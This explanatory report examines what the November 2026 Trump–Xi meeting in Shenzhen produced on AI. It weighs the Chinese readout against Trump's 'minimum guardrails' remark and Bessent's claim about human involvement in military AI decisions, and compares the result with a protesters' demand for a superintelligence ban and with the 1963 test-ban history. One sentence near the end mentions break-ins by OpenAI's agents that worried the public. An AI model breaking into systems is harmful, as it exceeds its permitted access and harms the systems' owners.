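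Ng's article is a news report, not a transcript, so either leader may have mentioned AI in a sentence she left out. In September, Trump had named AI in his public remarks and in a post before the talks, but in November he chose subjects where he could hope for a quick result. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy.

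The presidents also had very little time. Interpreters at such meetings often wait for the speaker to pause before they translate, which roughly doubles the time a conversation takes. If they did so in Shenzhen, the presidents had about half an hour of conversation, not counting translation. In that time they probably had to cover the trade truce, farm purchases, rare earths, chips, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. If AI safety was a seventh subject, an equal share would have been a little over four minutes.

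### How firm the evidence is

The SI Dialogue was probably on the agenda as a minor item. Bessent had linked it to the meeting nine days earlier, and Beijing had promised a round of talks that month. Four minutes would have been enough for Trump and Xi to endorse work their officials were already doing. A dispute over chips was at least as likely to come up, given the rule that took effect that day.

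A treaty banning superintelligence was almost certainly not on the summit agenda. The May summit shows that reporters can miss a short conversation, but a treaty would have been much harder to hide. Lawyers, diplomats and defence officials would all have had to work on it, and officials in this administration were already telling The New York Times about their quarrels over chips. Trump had also given no hint of changing his mind. According to *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026), he told the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen that same day that he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, a term he most likely uses for AI of every kind.

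The main reason for doubt is that Trump might propose a treaty that none of his officials had prepared. H.R. McMaster, one of his former national security advisers, told The New York Times that Trump believes he "can get the deal nobody else can get". Reagan similarly went beyond his brief in Reykjavik, but he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years, while Trump had spent the autumn arguing against limits on AI.

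## What the meeting produced on AI

Both governments confirm that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but they describe different results. China released its account the same day in a readout that its embassies posted, for example as the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The American account comes mostly from what Trump told NBC after the meeting and what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, after the trip.

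Reporters had little chance in China to check the two accounts against each other. Ordoñez (2026) reported in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* that Trump did not formally take questions there, although presidents usually do on foreign trips. He held his press conference at the White House the next day, without Xi.

Between them, the two versions contain five claims that bear on AI.

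| Claim | Who reported it | The other side's account | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control of AI | China | Trump said they had discussed the subject, but reports of his remarks don't mention this call | Chinese readout |
| Trump named "super intelligence" as an area of cooperation | China | Trump told NBC that both leaders had a strong interest in it | Chinese readout |
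| The two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship | China | Not in reports of the American interviews | Chinese readout; the plan itself is still to come |
| Both leaders favour guardrails on AI | Trump, to NBC | Not in the Chinese readout | None cited |
| Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Bessent, to CNBC | Not in the Chinese readout | None cited |

Reporters who covered the guardrails and the military claim relied on the interviews and cited no White House fact sheet. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), a short article based on other outlets' reporting, links to a fact sheet for the September summit. For Shenzhen it has only Trump's remarks and the Chinese account, and it notes that the Chinese account sets out no specific new AI rules. The article appeared within hours of the meeting, which may have been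 too early for a fact sheet, since the White House published September's only on the night after the talks. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the military part would work. On this evidence, the guardrails claim rests on Trump's word and the military claim on Bessent's.

### The Chinese readout

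The readout separates what each leader said from what the two sides agreed, and the AI passage is in Xi's part. He said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, prevent the security risks of AI and make sure AI "is always under human control". His sentence on AI ends a long paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud.

"Security risks" may be too narrow a translation. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so Xi could have meant accidents as well as hackers and spies. His mention of human control suggests that he meant both.

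None of this was new. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi had used the same phrase in Washington in September. He had also already proposed joint work against misuse. The readout does not mention the AI Dialogue, although its next round was due that month.

According to the Chinese readout, Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". Grouping super intelligence with farm products and energy suggests business more than safety, though such a short list is weak evidence either way. The readout uses "AI" in its account of Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" in the neighbouring paragraph on Trump's, so Beijing seems willing to report Trump's term but not to adopt it.

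The action plan is the only new undertaking that the readout attributes to both sides. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes it in almost the same words, as a plan for "building a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Xi uses the phrase much more loosely, for a relationship in which the two countries cooperate where they can and keep their disputes from escalating. That meaning is broad enough that the plan could include AI or almost any other subject. Neither Chinese account gives a deadline, an author or a list of subjects for the plan.

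### "Minimum guardrails"

Most readers learned of Trump's claim about guardrails second-hand, through reports of his NBC interview. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) includes among its key points his statement that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has more of the interview. In its version, Trump said the leaders had talked about SI, that both had a strong interest in it and that they favoured at least minimum guardrails. They had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

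BigGo's article may be unreliable on details. It converts dollar sums into yen, and its version of a speech Trump gave that day differs from the English in other reports, so its quotations were probably translated into Japanese and back. It also reports that the leaders agreed to keep the trade truce that expires in January, while AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, still treats the truce as undecided. BigGo's guardrails claim broadly matches what Reuters reported, though the word "minimum" is less certain.

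BigGo's headline also goes further than Trump did. Trump and Xi have said guardrails are good, but they have not yet promised to build any.

The missing definition matters because the possible definitions would require very different things. Amodei's bare minimum was a promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans both countries from developing such weapons by any means, so this promise would add little to their obligations. Testing models before release, which Bessent had expected the two sides to discuss, would require more of companies, especially if a failed test could delay a product. If Trump still thought of the Justice Department as the guardrail, the United States already had its minimum and would not have to do anything.

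It is also unclear whether the same guardrails would apply in both countries. Both presidents could truthfully say they favour guardrails even if each country wrote rules only for its own companies, as both already do to some extent.

Trump went further on Fox News, saying that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear, which cites Reuters. He probably said this before the meeting. A White House release of 19 November, *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), dates a live Fox interview from Shenzhen to "last night". Shenzhen is 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an evening broadcast in Washington on 18 November went out on the morning of the 19th in Shenzhen. Trump met Xi that afternoon.

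If that was the same interview, he was describing either his hopes or an earlier conversation. The two had at least one earlier chance to talk, because Ng reports that Xi welcomed him at the airport the day before. By early afternoon on the 19th, a headline linked from Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported Trump saying that Jensen Huang had come up briefly in talks with Xi. Bessent later said that the spying allegations involving Huang did not come up in the formal meeting. Both can be right if the presidents spoke more than once, in which case they may also have reached some of their agreement on AI outside the hour that the readout covers.

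### Trump's speech to APEC the same day

Before meeting Xi, Trump told other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", adding that "we won't allow that to happen, frankly". A Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard also includes milder remarks from the same passage. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful in managing" them.

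News organisations disagree on an important point, whether Trump said "robust" or "globalist". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also uses "robust". It relies on reports from the White House press pool, the small group of journalists who follow the president on behalf of the rest. But Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report, has him opposing "globalist" regulation, and News Made Clear attributes the same word to AFP. Either word is plausible. The pool reporters were close to the event, but this administration likes the word "globalist", and Kratsios had used it against AI governance in September.

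If Trump said "robust", he was objecting to strong rules of any kind, and a weak rule such as "minimum guardrails" could still be acceptable. If he said "globalist", he was objecting to rules that come from international bodies or bind everyone. Guardrails that each country sets for itself would then be fine, but a shared US–China standard might not be.

On either reading, Trump opposed "anything to control" SI hours before Xi asked him to help keep AI always under human control. Trump seems to have meant government control over an industry, while Xi meant human control over machines. Someone can oppose the first and support the second. But if a company builds a machine that people can't reliably control, a government that has ruled out controlling the company has few ways to respond.

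Another remark suggests that Trump would accept light rules. Asked about working with Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, he said he would not veto reasonable AI safeguards but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value, according to News Made Clear. The speech and the NBC interview are consistent only if the guardrails are modest enough not to slow anyone down much.

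### Bessent's claim about military decisions

Bessent's claim is more specific than Trump's and, if accurate, more important. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne reports that he counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

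These are three different rules. The first would require a person to take part in every military decision an AI system makes, which could include routing supply trucks. The second would let machines take small actions on their own. The third would apply only to the launch, so a general could order an offensive and then let software choose every target. Bessent was speaking on live television and presumably meant all three as the same rule, but officers following the agreement would need to know which version was right.

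"Major" is hard to define too. In January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The strike used very few weapons, but Iran responded by firing missiles at bases that housed American troops, and for several days a war looked possible. A definition based on the number of weapons or soldiers would miss a strike like that, and could also miss a cyberattack that blacked out a city.

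Human involvement can mean that a person must approve each attack, that a person watches the system and can stop it, or only that a person switched it on. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify what is appropriate for a given weapon. At UN talks on such weapons in 2018, China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous ones. But its definition was so narrow that it covered hardly any weapon unless, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Both governments could therefore accept Bessent's rule and change very little about what they build.

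Even real human involvement may not help much. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border with Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, with little information beyond what the computer gave them. Faster AI would make this worse. Military planners also have practical reasons to remove people, since an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that chooses its own target doesn't need the link.

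Compliance with the rule would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone runs with a human in charge depends on its software. A country could comply in peacetime and change the settings once a war began.

### Did Xi agree to it?

Xi may not have agreed to anything this specific. The Chinese readout includes his general statement about human control but does not mention weapons or armed forces. It lists Xi's chief of staff Cai Qi, foreign minister Wang Yi, vice premier He Lifeng and Huang Kunming, the Communist Party chief of Guangdong province, as taking part. None of these officials runs the armed forces, but the list ends with "and others", and Xi himself chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

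Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark into a military one. If AI must always be under human control, that includes in war, and an American listener could reasonably have heard Trump's assent as an agreement. Alternatively, the presidents may have discussed weapons and China left that out of its readout. Governments often omit things from readouts, and the Chinese military may not have wanted its options described in public.

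Trump's account makes the first explanation somewhat more likely. A rule about humans in military decisions would be an obvious example of a minimum guardrail, yet in BigGo's version Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed what the minimum was. Bessent gave an example a day later. He may have known more details than Trump chose to discuss on television, or he may have supplied them himself.

One phrase of Bessent's, however, suggests that there may be a written text. In defending the agreement, he referred to what follows "when it says that both sides agree". He may have been speaking loosely, so this is only a hint. If the two governments do have a written sentence, publishing it would settle most of these doubts. Reuters' story on the interview includes no reaction from Beijing.

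### Biden and Xi in Lima

Xi had agreed to something similar with Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, also during an APEC summit, when both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to follow.

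According to both governments' readouts from Lima, the leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two countries had therefore discussed military AI two years before Shenzhen, though only in very general terms.

Bessent's rule is wider than what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima. It covers nuclear launches, because launching a nuclear weapon is a major military action by any definition, and it also covers conventional attacks. Autonomy is spreading fastest in conventional weapons, and no country is known to want a computer to start a nuclear war on its own. An agreement that covered bombers, drone swarms and invasions would therefore be a real advance on Lima.

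In another respect it is weaker, because the Lima statement was about human *control* and Bessent spoke of humans being *involved*. A president who has ten minutes to approve a plan written by software is involved in the decision but may not meaningfully control it. The Lima statement also had a gap. It covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not mention the warning systems leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way, so a human could keep full control and still act on a machine's mistake.

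The 2026 commitment is also weaker in form. A Treasury secretary described it in an interview, whereas both governments published the 2024 Lima statement. The Lima statement is therefore better established, though it covers less.

Trump and Xi issued a joint statement with Putin in Shenzhen that day, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, which the three leaders agreed "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable. The statement does not mention AI or human control over nuclear weapons, though the latter would have fitted easily into the fourth point.

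The omission is weak evidence of what Trump and Xi agreed between themselves, because Putin would also have had to accept the sentence, and Russia had not joined the pledge that the United States and China made in Lima. But the declaration shows that officials had time to prepare a short joint text for that day, so they could presumably have written another for the United States and China alone. It would not have needed to be ambitious, since Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

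### Chips and the American lead

The two sides made no progress on their dispute over chips. Xi asked both sides to address each other's concerns on trade, which very likely included the 16 November rule, but Bessent said the next day that the restrictions were in place and that Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips "has been curtailed". The H200, which AsiaOne describes as second-tier, remained the most powerful Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind.

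He saw no conflict between this policy and the military agreement, which in his view had "nothing to do with competition". He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using to break into computer systems. He was right that the two positions are compatible. The agreement he described restricts how armies use AI but leaves companies free to make it as capable as they can, so two countries can race to build better AI while both refusing to let it start a war.

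## How the outcome compares with the demand

Trump and Xi did not agree in Shenzhen to ban superintelligence or to negotiate a ban. The demand therefore failed, whether the protesters wanted a finished treaty or only the start of talks.

| | What the demand requires | What the November meeting produced | Strong reading: a ban concluded | Weak reading: negotiations opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | A prohibition, or at least a shared aim to prohibit | Xi's call for human control; Trump's claim that both favour guardrails | Not met | Not met |
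| Shared definition | Words that single out AI beyond human cognitive abilities | Two names, "SI" and "AI", for the whole technology | Not met | Not met |
| Binding text | A treaty, or a joint undertaking to negotiate one | No published joint text on AI | Not met | Not met |
| Verification | Declared chips and inspections | Nothing | Not met | Not needed yet |
| Date for treaty talks | A day on which negotiators start | None | Does not apply | Not met |

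On the weak reading, a promise to negotiate would meet the demand even without a date, so the missing date matters less than the other failures. The promise would not need to settle verification either, because negotiators would spend much of their time working out the inspections. Trump and Xi did not publicly promise to negotiate.

The verdict on the weak reading is slightly less certain than the other, because Trump and Xi could in theory have made a private promise about AI. John F. Kennedy made a secret promise to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when he agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the public did not learn of it for years. But it would be strange for Trump to make such a promise hours after telling the APEC leaders that he opposed "anything to control" the technology.

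The outcome would still fall short of the demand if every American claim about the meeting were true. If the presidents signed a treaty on Bessent's military rule, OpenAI or DeepSeek could build a superintelligence and sell it to hospitals. If Trump's guardrails also turned out to be compulsory tests before release, a company would have to pass a test before selling a model, but it could train whatever it liked.

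Xi's statement that AI must always be under human control comes closest to the demand. The protesters could fairly argue to Beijing that a government holding this principle cannot consistently let anyone build a superintelligence if nobody knows how to control it. But that argument depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable, which neither government has accepted, and Xi may well think that Chinese engineers will learn to control whatever they build.

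### Whether the SI Dialogue counts as negotiation

The SI Dialogue is the best candidate for a negotiation that has already begun, but its stated purpose, to exchange views on risks and benefits, counts against calling it one. Officials can fulfil that purpose without agreeing on anything, whereas negotiators try to agree on a text.

The setting of the first session is also evidence against it. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This probably explains why both governments called the November round the "next" one. Trade consultations are a reasonable place to discuss chips, but a treaty on superintelligence would also need arms control lawyers, intelligence officials and people who understand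 how companies train models.

The two countries have had trouble with official AI talks before. Fudan University traces the talks to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, but the first round, in Geneva, came six months later. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, and Brookings warns that the same mismatch could recur.

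An exchange of views can still lead to a negotiation. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether countries could detect each other's nuclear tests. They finished in August, and formal negotiations on a test ban opened on 31 October. The SI Dialogue could do similar work if the two governments used it to study how each could verify that the other was keeping to a limit on training runs.

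There is no sign that they have, and China's public summary did not even list the subjects Bessent had named for the November round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the round, and by early December there was no sign that it had taken place.

The promised action plan for the wider relationship will probably include the dialogue, because in September Guo Jiakun called the dialogue integral to the vision of that relationship, according to Xinhua. Including it could make the talks more regular, but they would still not be treaty negotiations unless the governments also changed the purpose of the talks.

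### Ways to misread the result

AsiaOne explains that "super intelligence", or "SI", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Other outlets wrote "superintelligence", which could make the outcome seem closer to the protesters' demand than it was to a reader who follows the news casually. On 11 November Sputnik quoted Bessent on "a new dialogue with China on SI" and added "superintelligence" in square brackets. Three days later the protesters demanded a treaty on superintelligence. BigGo Finance's report on the summit also has the leaders discussing "superintelligence (SI)". These reports show only that Trump and Xi talked about AI, and are not evidence of a ban.

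Another mistake is to count September's results as November's. The dialogue and the incident channel are more concrete than anything on AI from Shenzhen, but they came out of the September summit, and Ng correctly credits the improved communication on AI risks to the earlier meetings. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced them. Its full title also mentions Trump hosting a state visit, which was the September summit, since he was the guest in Shenzhen. The two summits are easy to confuse because the next round of the dialogue was due in November.

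Xi's call for human control also dates from September, so the new results from November are the promised action plan and the American claims about guardrails and military decisions.

It would also be a mistake to treat those American claims as joint commitments. The headline on Udinmwen's article presents it as fact that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. AsiaOne's headline for the same story attributes the claim to Bessent, which matters because the Chinese readout does not mention any such agreement. The action plan needs the same caution because it comes from the Chinese side.

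Finally, the governments had arranged their talks weeks before the rally, so it should not be credited with them. Washington and Beijing agreed in May to hold talks of some kind and announced the dialogue seven weeks before the protesters gathered outside OpenAI. Bessent described the agenda four days before the rally. If the delayed round takes place in December, its timing will not be evidence that the rally caused it. Trazzi's group had been marching since March and may have had some influence on the general mood, but the public appeals by Amodei and Altman shortly before the September summit seem more likely to have influenced what the governments did there.

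The presidents did not do what the rally asked, but that does not show the rally was pointless. American campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in 1957 to stop nuclear testing, and even a partial ban took six years.

### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

People who think small steps lead to treaties can point to that partial ban. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed an agreement to set up a hotline between their capitals. On 5 August, the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The AI incident channel resembles the hotline, so perhaps a treaty could soon follow it too.

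But the hotline probably did not cause the test ban. Formal negotiations on a ban had begun in October 1958, more than four years before the hotline agreement. The two agreements came close together largely because the Cuban missile crisis led both governments to want them. During the crisis, a message between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could take half a day to arrive, which showed the need for a hotline. The crisis also frightened both leaders into seeking an agreement on weapons.

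The earlier talks mattered because they showed the negotiators exactly where they disagreed. Seismic instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. The negotiators never agreed on a number. They left underground tests out of the treaty and then finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks.

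The United States and China have no comparable record on AI. They held one day of talks in Geneva in 2024 and a session within the trade consultations in September 2026, and they have not yet reached the question of how many inspections to allow.

The treaty banned only tests that each side could detect from far away. In September 1949 an American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb, so the United States could detect the test without needing a spy or inspector inside the Soviet Union. It announced the test before Moscow did.

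AI training is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. A nuclear explosion is also easy to define, whereas negotiators of an AI treaty would first have to agree on what superintelligence is and at what point a developer has come too close to it.

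Kennedy and Khrushchev also both wanted a treaty. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that talks would be held in Moscow and said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Both countries gave up fairly little under the treaty, since they already had large arsenals and could go on testing underground. Trump has shown no sign of wanting an agreement on AI, and a ban on superintelligence would require him to abandon a race he thinks the United States is winning.

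Public pressure is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. Fallout from nuclear tests had reached the milk children drank, alarming parents in several countries. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, a majority of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development. But scientists could measure fallout in children's teeth, whereas the disaster Trazzi fears has not happened and would leave no time for a treaty afterwards. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents have worried people, but they have not frightened governments the way the Cuban missile crisis did.

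The history of US–China hotlines is also discouraging. The two countries agreed to set up a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. Neither led to a treaty limiting either country's weapons.

Small steps can still be worth taking. Kelly and colleagues argued after the September summit that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. That seems right, because officials who have never met are likely to handle a crisis badly. Scher and colleagues also put secure lines of communication early in their sequence of steps towards a ban. Such lines probably make a treaty a little more likely, but the conditions that produced the 1963 treaty are mostly missing.

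The most useful lesson from 1963 may be that negotiators got a treaty by leaving out underground tests, which they could not check. For AI, this might mean banning only the largest training runs, in data centres too big to hide. Such a treaty would be much easier to agree than a full ban on superintelligence, but it would have the same weakness as the original. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. If companies could keep improving their methods with smaller training runs, or move to a country outside the treaty, the race would continue where it is harder to monitor.

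### Reactions to the result

Some news organisations presented the day in Shenzhen as a disagreement about AI. Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) described the day as a sign of "different approaches to AI governance". This matches what the leaders said in public, although Trump's remarks to NBC about guardrails suggest that they were a little closer in private.

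China analysts thought that the new American chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would test a fragile détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). None of these issues is about superintelligence, but a treaty would need two governments that can at least keep a trade truce.

Specialists who commented shortly before the summit set a much lower standard than the protesters did. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still had no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have fixed either problem, so the result disappoints even by a standard that doesn't include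 a ban on superintelligence.

By Davis's argument, the meeting left the problem where it was, because each government still had no assurance that the other would slow down.

### The Miami meeting and the UN call

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of the year, and trade is likely to take up much of it. Officials have yet to settle the tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports from each side or the future of the tariff truce, and AsiaOne expects both to be left for the Miami meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

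In Miami, the presidents could meet the weak form of the protesters' demand with one joint sentence opening negotiations on a ban. That looks very unlikely, because the two summits are less than four weeks apart and Trump's objections to controlling AI have not changed. They could more realistically set a date for the overdue round of the AI dialogue.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026). His proposal has a deadline and independent oversight, which the Shenzhen result lacks, and it would include countries that a US–China treaty leaves out. But Guterres cannot bind any government, and his proposal aims to manage AI risks rather than ban superintelligence.

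The two governments will probably also receive it differently. In September a reporter asked Guo whether the US–China dialogue would be enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide, and he replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel. Trump had rejected global regulation of AI four days before Guterres spoke.

A year is a short time to negotiate a global agreement, but it is possible. Governments negotiated the UN's framework convention on climate change in about 15 months, between February 1991 and May 1992, partly by leaving out binding limits on emissions, which they then argued about for years. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, before his deadline.
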